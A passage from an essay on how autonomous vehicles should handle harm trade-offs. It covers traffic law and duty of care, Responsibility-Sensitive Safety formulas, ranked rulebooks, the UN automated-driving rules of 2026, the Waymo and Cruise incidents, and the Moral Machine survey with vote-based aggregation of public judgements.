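A driving instructor could settle the overtaking example without arithmetic. Suppose it happens on a German country road with a solid centre line. German law requires cars to leave at least 2 metres when passing a cyclist outside towns, which rules out the close pass (option A), and the solid line rules out the wide pass (option B). Even without the line, a driver may not overtake into the path of an oncoming car. The autonomous car therefore has to wait behind the cyclist.

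Cases like this suggest that autonomous vehicles need no moral theory of their own. Legislators have already weighed the cyclist's safety against the motorist's time, and a planner that obeys the traffic code applies their decision. Following the code also answers Himmelreich's political objection to trolley cases. People who disagree about morality still have to share the road, and a traffic code gives them common rules that voters can change. Other road users already know the code, so they can predict what a law-abiding car will do.

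The view runs into trouble where the law gives no answer, and where obeying it would hurt someone.

### The duty of care

No traffic code can list every situation, so the law adds a general duty of care, which requires drivers to act as a reasonably careful person would towards anyone they might harm. A driver who passes a parked van at the speed limit breaks no specific rule, but may still be negligent if children are playing beside it.

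In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as an inequality. Someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. The right-hand side is the same product of probability and severity that planners use for risk. Suppose that creeping past the van costs a passenger 4 seconds, worth 2 cents at $18 an hour, and removes a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the precaution is worth 10 cents, so a careful driver creeps.

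Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows that the duty of care still requires weighing a passenger's time against a stranger's safety. Judges and juries decide how much weight to give each, usually after somebody has been hurt, while an engineer has to decide before that happens.

J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues based a full account of driving on this duty in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. In ordinary traffic, the car obeys the traffic code and takes reasonable care towards everyone. A situation becomes exceptional when obeying the code would lead to a collision, typically because someone else has breached their own duty. The car may then break the code to avoid the collision, as long as it doesn't breach its duty of care to anyone else. If it can't avoid the collision, it should reduce the severity without drawing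 in anyone who wasn't already involved.

If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car may cross a solid line into an empty lane, but not into a lane where a motorcyclist is approaching. It also may not drive onto the pavement and kill an elderly man to save its five passengers from a truck. Lawlor reached the same conclusion by thinking about responsibility.

These principles are practical, and most people would probably accept them. But they are still a moral theory, one that a utilitarian would reject, because they rule out harming an uninvolved person no matter how many people already in danger that would save. They resemble Foot's view that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. The law gives this theory a public standing that a philosopher's proposal lacks. That is a good reason for a company to adopt the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

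The principles also leave some choices open. If a car's brakes fail with three people on one path and one on the other, it may not be clear that any of the four is less involved than the rest. Crossing into an empty lane always carries a small risk that someone will come round the bend, so a designer still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A vehicle's planning software needs a numerical definition of "careful". In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, slow down where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

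The best-known formula gives the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = v₁ × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v₁ + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2 × b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes a bad case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it plausibly can, at b₂. The following car accelerates at rate a during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at only b₁, its guaranteed minimum.

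Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, and the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower will brake at no less than 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 23 metres. When the gap falls below that, the follower must brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved mathematically that there would be no collisions if every road user followed rules of this kind and the assumed limits held. In real traffic others break the rules, so a car that follows RSS may still crash, but it should not be at fault.

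The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Assuming that the follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 cuts the safe distance from 23 metres to 14. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements a different safety model, taken from UN Regulation 157, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the follower and 7 for the car ahead. With those values, the RSS distance would be about 17 metres. Whoever chooses the braking figures is making a trade-off, because a longer gap protects people better against a sudden stop but slows traffic and encourages other drivers to cut in.

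IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to state. These include how hard the car ahead might brake and how fast a nearby pedestrian might move. The standard leaves the values to the developer or the regulator, so two companies can both conform to it while one's cars keep a gap of 14 metres and the other's keep 23.

RSS also gives little guidance on who should get hurt. It determines which party caused a dangerous situation and what each must do to end it. Once a collision is certain, a car that has done everything RSS requires has no instruction on whether to hit a cyclist or a van.

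### Rulebooks

When rules conflict, a planner needs a way to choose which one takes priority. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed using a rulebook, which is a set of ranked rules. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a path violates it, with 0 for full compliance. Path X is at least as good as path Y if, for every rule that X violates more badly than Y does, Y violates some higher-ranked rule more badly than X does.

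The table applies a small rulebook to the overtaking example, with invented violations and the option of waiting restored.

| Rule, highest first | A: close | B: wide | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave cyclists 2 metres | 1 metre short | 0 | 0 |
| Don't cross a solid line | 0 | 1 metre over | 0 |
| Avoid delay | 0 | 0 | 30 seconds |

The top rule eliminates the close pass. The next rule eliminates the wide pass, which would put the car a metre over the line, so the car waits. Because the rules are strictly ranked, it keeps waiting even after thirty minutes, whereas in a weighted cost function a long enough delay would eventually outweigh crossing the line.

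Rulebooks handle justified rule-breaking well because they rank their rules. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid the child only by crossing a solid line, the rule against hitting people outranks the rule about the line, so the car crosses. ISO 39003 contradicts itself on this manoeuvre, and its drafters would have had to notice the contradiction if they had ranked their rules.

Censi and colleagues' rulebook lets designers leave some rules unranked, so a national regulator can add a ranking that suits local law without rewriting the rest. But where two rules remain unranked, several paths may be acceptable, and the planner needs a criterion from outside the rulebook to choose among them.

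A strict ranking also gives absurd results when violations are tiny. A car that passes a cyclist at 1.99 metres has broken the top rule, and would have to cross the solid line by a metre to make up the missing centimetre. Designers can ignore violations below a threshold, as they can with very small risks of death, but someone then has to justify the threshold.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

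On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two documents with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties, including the EU and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, while global technical regulations are templates that each country can choose whether to turn into law. Both documents cover systems at level 3 and above.

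The UN regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) also lists duties to comply with traffic rules, avoid collisions and respond appropriately when something fails. Manufacturers must demonstrate all this in a safety case and keep reporting on the vehicles after they go on sale.

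Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the duties in the draft that bear most directly on harm. The ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it can't avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". The draft set no numerical performance limits. None of the accounts by Sidley, Gardner or UN News mentions a rule on choosing between people. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that the changes of May and June 2026 were mostly editorial, apart from some on fallback and data recording. It is therefore unlikely that such a rule was added late, though this is indirect evidence about the adopted text.

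The two duties together would settle many dilemmas. Suppose that braking in lane gives one pedestrian a 60% chance of death, while swerving into a stopped car gives each of its three occupants a 25% chance. Braking results in fewer expected deaths, 0.6 against 0.75, but swerving is better for the worst-off person. A manufacturer needn't choose between minimizing deaths and protecting the worst-off person, because the swerve would cause a new collision. The limits on swerving in UN Regulation 157 would also rule it out.

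If the car's brakes have failed and it will hit someone on either path, the decision depends entirely on "severity". An engineer can't tell whether that means the total harm, the worst single injury or the energy of the impact.

"Cause" also needs interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal that a manufacturer should analyse the root cause of any collision during testing and show that it has dealt with the ADS's part in it. For collisions after the vehicle is on sale, the proposal refers to the law of the country where they happened. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, says that some collisions are unavoidable, such as those with road users who suddenly appear, and so shouldn't automatically count as failures. This is reasonable if the car was already driving slowly past the van. If it wasn't, an investigator who starts the analysis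 when the child appears will miss the important earlier decision about speed.

An expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some of the other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put the matter off for further study.

### When the rules take effect

Reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. UN News expected this about a month after the vote, but a UN official told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027, in a story that The Straits Times carried as *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The treaty procedure supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July. Regulation 185 will count as adopted and enter into force six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of the parties, which means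 at least 13, object in that time. As of early December 2026 it is not in force, but it should be by the end of January.

The global technical regulation didn't require such a wait. On 24 June, twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted to add it to the registry of the 1998 agreement, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote alone doesn't change any national law. The US road safety agency NHTSA explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text.

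Work on the rules continues. At a meeting in October, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Japan raised the problem that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a car with an end-to-end system acted as it did. GlobalAutoRegs lists both issues among the subjects for a second phase. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

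### Who the careful driver is

The competent and careful driver is hypothetical, so a manufacturer has to define one. It might build a mathematical model of an attentive person with a fixed reaction time, or study records of real drivers and exclude those who were drunk or distracted. It could also list the behaviour that people expect of a good driver. Proposed UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow any of these approaches, with no preference among them. The manufacturer would have to explain its choice and allow for national differences.

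A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how much the choice of standard matters. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school during drop-off. A Waymo robotaxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo said a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to a peer-reviewed model.

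By that comparison the robotaxi did much better than a careful driver. But the model assumes the same approach speed for both, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at that hour. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 would, over the same distance, stop one that started at 15.9 mph (√(17² − 6²)). At 15 mph, the same braking would have prevented the collision. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time, which the model does not assess.

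The standard also has a flaw that better models won't fix. The law excuses careful drivers for their human limits, so a person in a sudden emergency needn't choose as well as someone with time to think. But the designer of an autonomous vehicle has months to think, and the car has sensors on every side. A car that only matches a careful human may injure people it could easily have spared. The UN rules set the human driver as a minimum, but a company that meets it has less legal reason to go further.

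### The British act and its safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same comparison. It requires the transport minister to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. A vehicle must also travel legally, which the act defines as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

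That definition is more realistic than a flat duty to obey the law, because no fleet will drive millions of miles without an infraction, and a few infractions may be justified. The word "acceptably" leaves the minister and the regulator to decide what counts as acceptable. In July 2026, Gardner said much of the detail was still to come in secondary legislation and guidance, and expected Britain's technical requirements to follow the UN rules.

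Neither aim guarantees a fair distribution of risk. As Hölzer warned, crashes can become rarer overall while danger shifts from people in cars to pedestrians or cyclists.

British lawmakers were already aware of this worry. In the joint report that led to the act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed three possible standards for safety: that of a competent and careful driver, that of a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and that of a driver who is safer than average. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low, and the report discusses the fair distribution of risk under its own heading. Because the act leaves the content of the principles largely open, the minister could add a limit on risk to vulnerable road users without new primary legislation.

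### School buses

Some failures of deployed vehicles involve no moral puzzle. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because a child may cross in front of it. In the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing such buses illegally, several of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, and federal investigators opened inquiries. No child was hurt in the reported cases.

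The episode supports using the law as a standard. The rule is exact, and a school district with cameras on its buses could count the violations without access to Waymo's code. Nobody outside the company could have checked in this way whether the cars were distributing risk fairly.

The rule also reflects knowledge that a planner may lack. A car that detects an empty road beside a bus may calculate a low risk and drive on. The law requires it to stop anyway, because there may be a child whom neither a driver nor a sensor can see yet. A designer who let the car break the rule whenever it estimated a low risk would remove this protection where the estimate is least reliable.

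### The Cruise crash of 2023

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is harder to judge by the traffic code. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi then moved towards the kerb to get out of traffic, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

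The rule to clear the lane was sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The duty to stay put after injuring someone is also sensible. Which of the two applies depends on where the injured person is, and the software had not located the person. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking into it.

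The careful-driver standard gives the right answer where a list of rules might not. Under that standard, a car that can't determine what happened in an impact should stay still until someone has checked. A designer could have written that rule beforehand, but apparently no one at Cruise had thought of a person trapped under the car.

The UN rules now contain a requirement on behaviour after a collision. A proposed clarification, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns cars that must move before anyone can verify that their ADS is working. A car stalled on a railway crossing would be an example. But to avoid dragging the woman in San Francisco, the Cruise car needed to check what was underneath it. Checking the ADS alone would not have been enough, since the car was able to drive.

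California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators. A standard that depends on a manufacturer's own safety case and incident reports works only if the manufacturer tells the truth, or if the authority can get the vehicle's data without the manufacturer's help. The data-recording duty in the UN rules is therefore as important as the duty to drive carefully.

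### When a car should break the law

The clearest reason to break a traffic rule is to let an emergency vehicle through. A driver at a red light might creep over the line or mount the kerb to make way for an ambulance. Whether this is legal varies by country. An autonomous car that never does it may delay the ambulance, just as robotaxis in San Francisco delayed fire engines by stopping in front of them.

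Regulators are only beginning to deal with this. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments, due by July 2027, on new voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on emergency responders and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. The UN rules forbid an automated driving system from unreasonably disrupting traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed explaining that a car may still join a motorway or wait to turn, even though others then have to adjust their speed.

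Human drivers also break the law for worse reasons. Many roll slowly through stop signs when no one seems to be near, and Tesla let its cars do the same in early versions of a driver-assistance system. NHTSA objected, and in 2022 Tesla recalled the software in about 54,000 cars. Stop signs, like the school bus rule, protect people whom the driver has failed to notice. Rolling through one saves a few seconds and nearly always does no harm, but a company that programs the exception applies it at every junction its cars reach.

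The ambulance and stop sign cases differ in who benefits. Gerdes and colleagues would let a car break the traffic code to protect someone, as long as it takes due care for everyone else, but not to save the passenger time. This rule is workable, but it leaves out a common kind of case. If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line for twenty minutes, hardly anyone would want the car to wait behind it, though nobody is in danger. Some traffic codes make an exception for obstructions. Where they don't, a careful human driver crosses the line when the road is clear, so a car can't meet a standard that requires it both to obey the law and to drive as a careful human would.

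### Planners that respond to people's reasons

Two papers from Delft University of Technology propose grounds on which a car could make such decisions. Both draw on the idea of meaningful human control, which holds that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor to an ordinary planner. The supervisor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of a cyclist, the car's occupant (called the driver in the paper) and a policymaker. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must look for a new path, and may lower the penalty for entering areas that traffic rules forbid.

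The policymaker cares about staying in lane and the driver about time:

policymaker's score = e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line)

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (seconds spent close behind the cyclist − 10))

Each score is 1 until the car crosses the line or the ten seconds are up. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further once the car has stayed that close for more than 5 seconds.

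In a simulation of a car behind a slow cyclist, the car with the ordinary planner never overtook and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, it followed for about 11 seconds, crossed the centre line to pass, and arrived after 18 seconds. The simulation illustrates a fair objection to the instructor's verdict, which is that waiting is also bad for the cyclist, who may find a car close behind frightening. But the car could reduce that problem by dropping back, without breaking any rule.

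The formulas penalise breaking the law very lightly. At 0.2 per metre, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line. The oncoming driver, whom the line exists to protect, has no score. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds can't capture a decision such as whether it is safe to pass with traffic approaching. They also say the supervisor signals a conflict between people's reasons without resolving it.

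The companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), compares a car's options behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking and no one is coming the other way. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weight on all three people, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other weights favoured other options, and even small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

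The method is meant to respect the cyclist's reasons, yet it favours the closest pass, partly because of how it scores each manoeuvre. It averages each person's score over the whole manoeuvre. In a 20-second manoeuvre, one second of extreme danger to the cyclist can lower the cyclist's average by at most 0.05, while a long wait lowers the driver's score for many seconds. The policymaker's score covers only lane discipline, so a legal minimum passing distance would have no effect on it.

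Suryana and colleagues offer the scores to expose trade-offs, and they don't endorse breaking the law. They suggest that an approval authority could use the scores to examine a car's planned behaviour without seeing its source code. They also note that a police officer may treat compliance as yes or no, whatever score the formula gives a car that is half a metre over the line.

A legislature that thinks a car should be able to pass such a cyclist can change the rule for everyone. Britain's Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid centre line to overtake a cyclist who is doing 10 mph or less, if the road ahead is clear. That exception would allow a car to pass the cyclist in the simulation, but not the one in the overtaking example, because of the oncoming car.

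## Public moral judgements as a source of principles

Traffic law and ethics codes leave some harm trade-offs open, and a designer could try to settle them by asking the public. Suppose 70% of people in a survey want the car in the overtaking example to swing wide (option B) and give the cyclist more room. The designer could treat this result as evidence that option B is right. They could also treat it as a source of legitimacy, since a company has no obvious authority to decide how much risk strangers should bear, and the strangers' agreement might provide that authority. Or they could use it to predict that people will buy, ride in and tolerate cars that swing wide.

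Each use calls for a different survey. Someone who wants evidence should ask people who understand the situation and have thought about it, even if there are few of them. Someone who wants legitimacy needs to reach everyone the cars may hurt, including people who will never ride in one. For a forecast, the answers of likely customers and voters matter most, whether or not these people have good reasons for them.

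Part of the case for treating opinion as evidence is the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each person independently has a 55% chance of finding it. A majority of 1,001 people will then be right about 99.9% of the time. But asking more people cancels out only random mistakes, not shared ones. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

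### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known survey of this kind in *The Moral Machine experiment*. They launched a website in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a baby, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors see 13 dilemmas in a session and click on the outcome they prefer in each.

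The software varied nine factors. Six were the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether a group was in the car or on the road, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each. This is the probability that people spare characters with some feature, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varied. The AMCE was 0.49 for young against elderly characters. The dilemmas about age always set a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and people spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The AMCE was only 0.06 for staying on course against swerving, so people preferred staying about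 53% of the time.

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare those crossing legally, those of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians, with the preference weakening in that order. Among individual characters, they spared babies, children and pregnant women most often, and criminals less often than dogs.

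With so many answers, the margins of error are tiny, but the effects are still easy to misread. An effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone spares the young in three dilemmas out of four, or that three quarters of people always do and the rest never do. The sizes also depend on the design. The main analysis included no dilemmas such as men against men, in which sex can't make a difference. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status, and increase those of legality, staying on course and being outside the car. A designer therefore can't copy the effects into a cost function as the relative values of different lives.

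### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues then scored each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on all nine preferences and repeatedly merged the most similar countries into groups, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

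The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. All three favour pedestrians and people crossing legally to about the same extent.

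Some of these differences correlate with social conditions. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally, perhaps because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. These correlations don't establish causes, but they make it harder to treat the answers as evidence of what is right. If a preference for executives over homeless people increases with inequality, it may reflect what people are used to more than insight into whose life matters.

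Personal background mattered little within the sample. Awad and colleagues split respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of the nine preferences reversed in any group.

### Who took part

The respondents were self-selected. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, 27% were women, and most were university-educated people in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population on age, sex, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers.

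This is reassuring only about the characteristics they could reweight. People who enjoy a game about whom to kill may have different moral views from people of the same age and income who would not play it. The sample is weakest as a source of legitimacy, because it excludes people without internet access, who can still be hit by a driverless car. It is better as a forecast, and Awad and colleagues argue that it resembles the early market for driverless cars.

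The forecast was that consumers would need to understand the ethical principles in these vehicles before switching to them, and that a strong backlash would inevitably follow if a car sacrificed children in a dilemma. So far, people seem less demanding. Waymo gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, though few of its riders can know how the car would choose between two victims. The prediction of a backlash remains untested, because no robotaxi is known to have faced such a choice.

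### An option to treat people equally

The website's dilemmas gave visitors no way to answer that a car should ignore someone's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by surveying 2,352 people from samples chosen to resemble the US and British populations. About half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the reverse. The others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those who could pick equal treatment did so.

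In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to mention killing. It now said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it, with 92.6% wanting cars to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% social status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered age, sex and status.

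Bigman and Gray argue that if the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to how the first study worded its options. Two were that the car should kill someone, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been worded as the car killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Awad and colleagues pointed out that the less flattering wording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

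They also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could move after a session to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint meant that the factor shouldn't matter. The table compares the three methods and lists the factors in order of their effect in the original experiment.

| Choice | Original dilemmas | Most common slider position | Most common answer in Bigman and Gray's first study, with equality allowed |
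|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans | Humans | Not asked |
| More or fewer people | More | More | More |
| Young or elderly | Young | Young | Equal |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Legally | Legally | Equal |
| Higher or lower status | Higher | Equal | Equal |
| Fit or unfit | Fit | Equal | Equal |
| Women or men | Women | Equal | Equal |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians | Equal | Equal |
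| Stay or swerve | Stay | Equal | Equal |

People prefer to save more people whichever method is used, but their preferences about status, fitness and sex largely disappear when they can reject them. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the choices about status may have revealed a bias that respondents would not want a car to act on.

The results on age are harder to interpret. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but most slider users favoured the young. Each slider started roughly where the visitor's earlier choices had put it, which may have pulled answers towards those choices, although the preference for high status disappeared even so. People may also hold inconsistent views. Answers to a general policy question seem more relevant to legitimacy, because the question is closer to what a legislature votes on. Responses to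 a picture of particular victims may better predict how people will react to a crash in the news.

### Turning answers into votes

No survey can cover every situation a car may face. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for people to vote, in effect, on dilemmas they have never seen. It used 18.3 million of the website's answers, from 1.3 million people.

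Their system first builds a model of each voter, which gives a weight to each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of children or whether the group is crossing legally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The model then predicts how likely the voter is to prefer outcome x to outcome z:

probability = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Here Φ, a function based on the bell curve, turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The system then averages all the voters' weights into a single model. In a crash, the car scores its options with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score, a calculation fast enough for an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for models of this type, that option would be a winner under common voting rules, so the designer doesn't have to choose among them.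 *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) develops further tests of which voting rules suit the scheme.

Averaging voters' scores can change the result of a vote. Suppose three voters must choose between sparing two pedestrians and sparing one passenger. The first scores the pedestrians 1 point higher, the second scores them half a point higher, and the third scores the passenger 2.5 points higher. The average favours the passenger by a third of a point, although two of the three voters prefer the pedestrians. If the standard normal distribution function, Φ, is used to convert each voter's score difference into a probability of voting for the pedestrians, a full vote gives the pedestrians an expected 51%.

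Such reversals were rare in the real data. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. But these figures don't measure how well the individual models match the people they represent. Each person had made about 14 choices, which is very little information for setting 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features and 30 choices per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

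Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging affects minorities. They modelled a population of two groups, each with uniform views, and found that the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes. By their formula, that share falls as the groups disagree more often. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, but only 13% if they disagree about five in six.

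People might also exaggerate their views to shift the average. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the majority can always cancel out the minority's influence this way. Whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

An ordinary majority vote on each dilemma would also give the minority nothing, so the objection counts most against the hope that averaging would produce a fair compromise. Feffer and colleagues discuss the alternative of following the preferences of one person picked at random. This gives each group its share and removes the reason to exaggerate, but identical cars might then act differently in identical crashes. The researchers would rather have people discuss their disagreements, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups, than leave everything to a formula.

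### From what people want to what a car should do

Even if all of these technical problems were solved and a designer knew exactly what the public wanted, it wouldn't follow that the car ought to do it. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "cars should treat people as most people want them to," which is itself a moral claim. This premise looks doubtful when most people want to favour executives over homeless people.

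Awad and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake. They say policymakers needn't follow public opinion but should know what it is and be ready to explain decisions that depart from it. Noothigattu and colleagues go further, with a system that acts on the vote. They argue that because ethicists have disagreed for centuries, society's judgement is the best available approximation to the right answer. But disagreement among experts doesn't make a popular vote reliable, especially if voters share a bias.

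A defender of surveys can reply that philosophers rely on intuitions too. Foot and Thomson tested principles against their own judgements about tram cases, and it would be odd to count their judgements as evidence and ignore everyone else's. In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed using public attitudes as one input to a process that looks for coherence between attitudes and ethical principles, and giving the attitudes more influence where reasonable people disagree. Such a process could keep the preference for saving more lives, which several moral theories support, and discard the preference for high status, which hardly any theory supports. The principles would then settle many questions, and the survey would matter most for those they leave open.

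Human rights create a separate problem for basing principles on public judgements, because they exist partly to protect people from majorities. German and EU law forbid cars to weigh personal characteristics when choosing between lives, so a survey could not authorise a car to give a homeless person less protection. In Germany, even a constitutional amendment cannot change the principle of human dignity on which the courts rely.

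Voting could still operate within legal limits. Noothigattu and colleagues intend their system only for cases that technical measures and legal constraints have failed to settle. A European carmaker would have to remove age, sex, fitness and profession from the 23 features. The remaining features would mainly be the number of people, whether they were in the car, and whether they were crossing legally. The public clearly favours saving more people, and Awad and colleagues note that the German Ethics Commission left this partly open. But the Commission doubted whether anyone may endanger a person who was safe in order to save others, and voting doesn't resolve that doubt.

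### Judgements about ordinary traffic

Like trolley cases, the website's dilemmas leave out uncertainty. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

Björn Meder and colleagues, in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), studied moral judgements under risk and uncertainty, which the Moral Machine left out. Many people judged it best for a car to stay in its lane and brake, even when swerving had a lower expected harm. The weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine may therefore understate how much people want cars to do so when the outcome of swerving is unknown.

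Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević, in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (2023), argue for replacing trolley cases with everyday traffic scenes in virtual reality. In their model, people judge the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and its consequences. In one scene, a parent driving a child to school comes to a traffic light. The parent may be caring or abusive, may stop or drive through, and may or may not have an accident. These options give eight versions of the scene, and comparing people's judgements of them shows how much weight people give each element.

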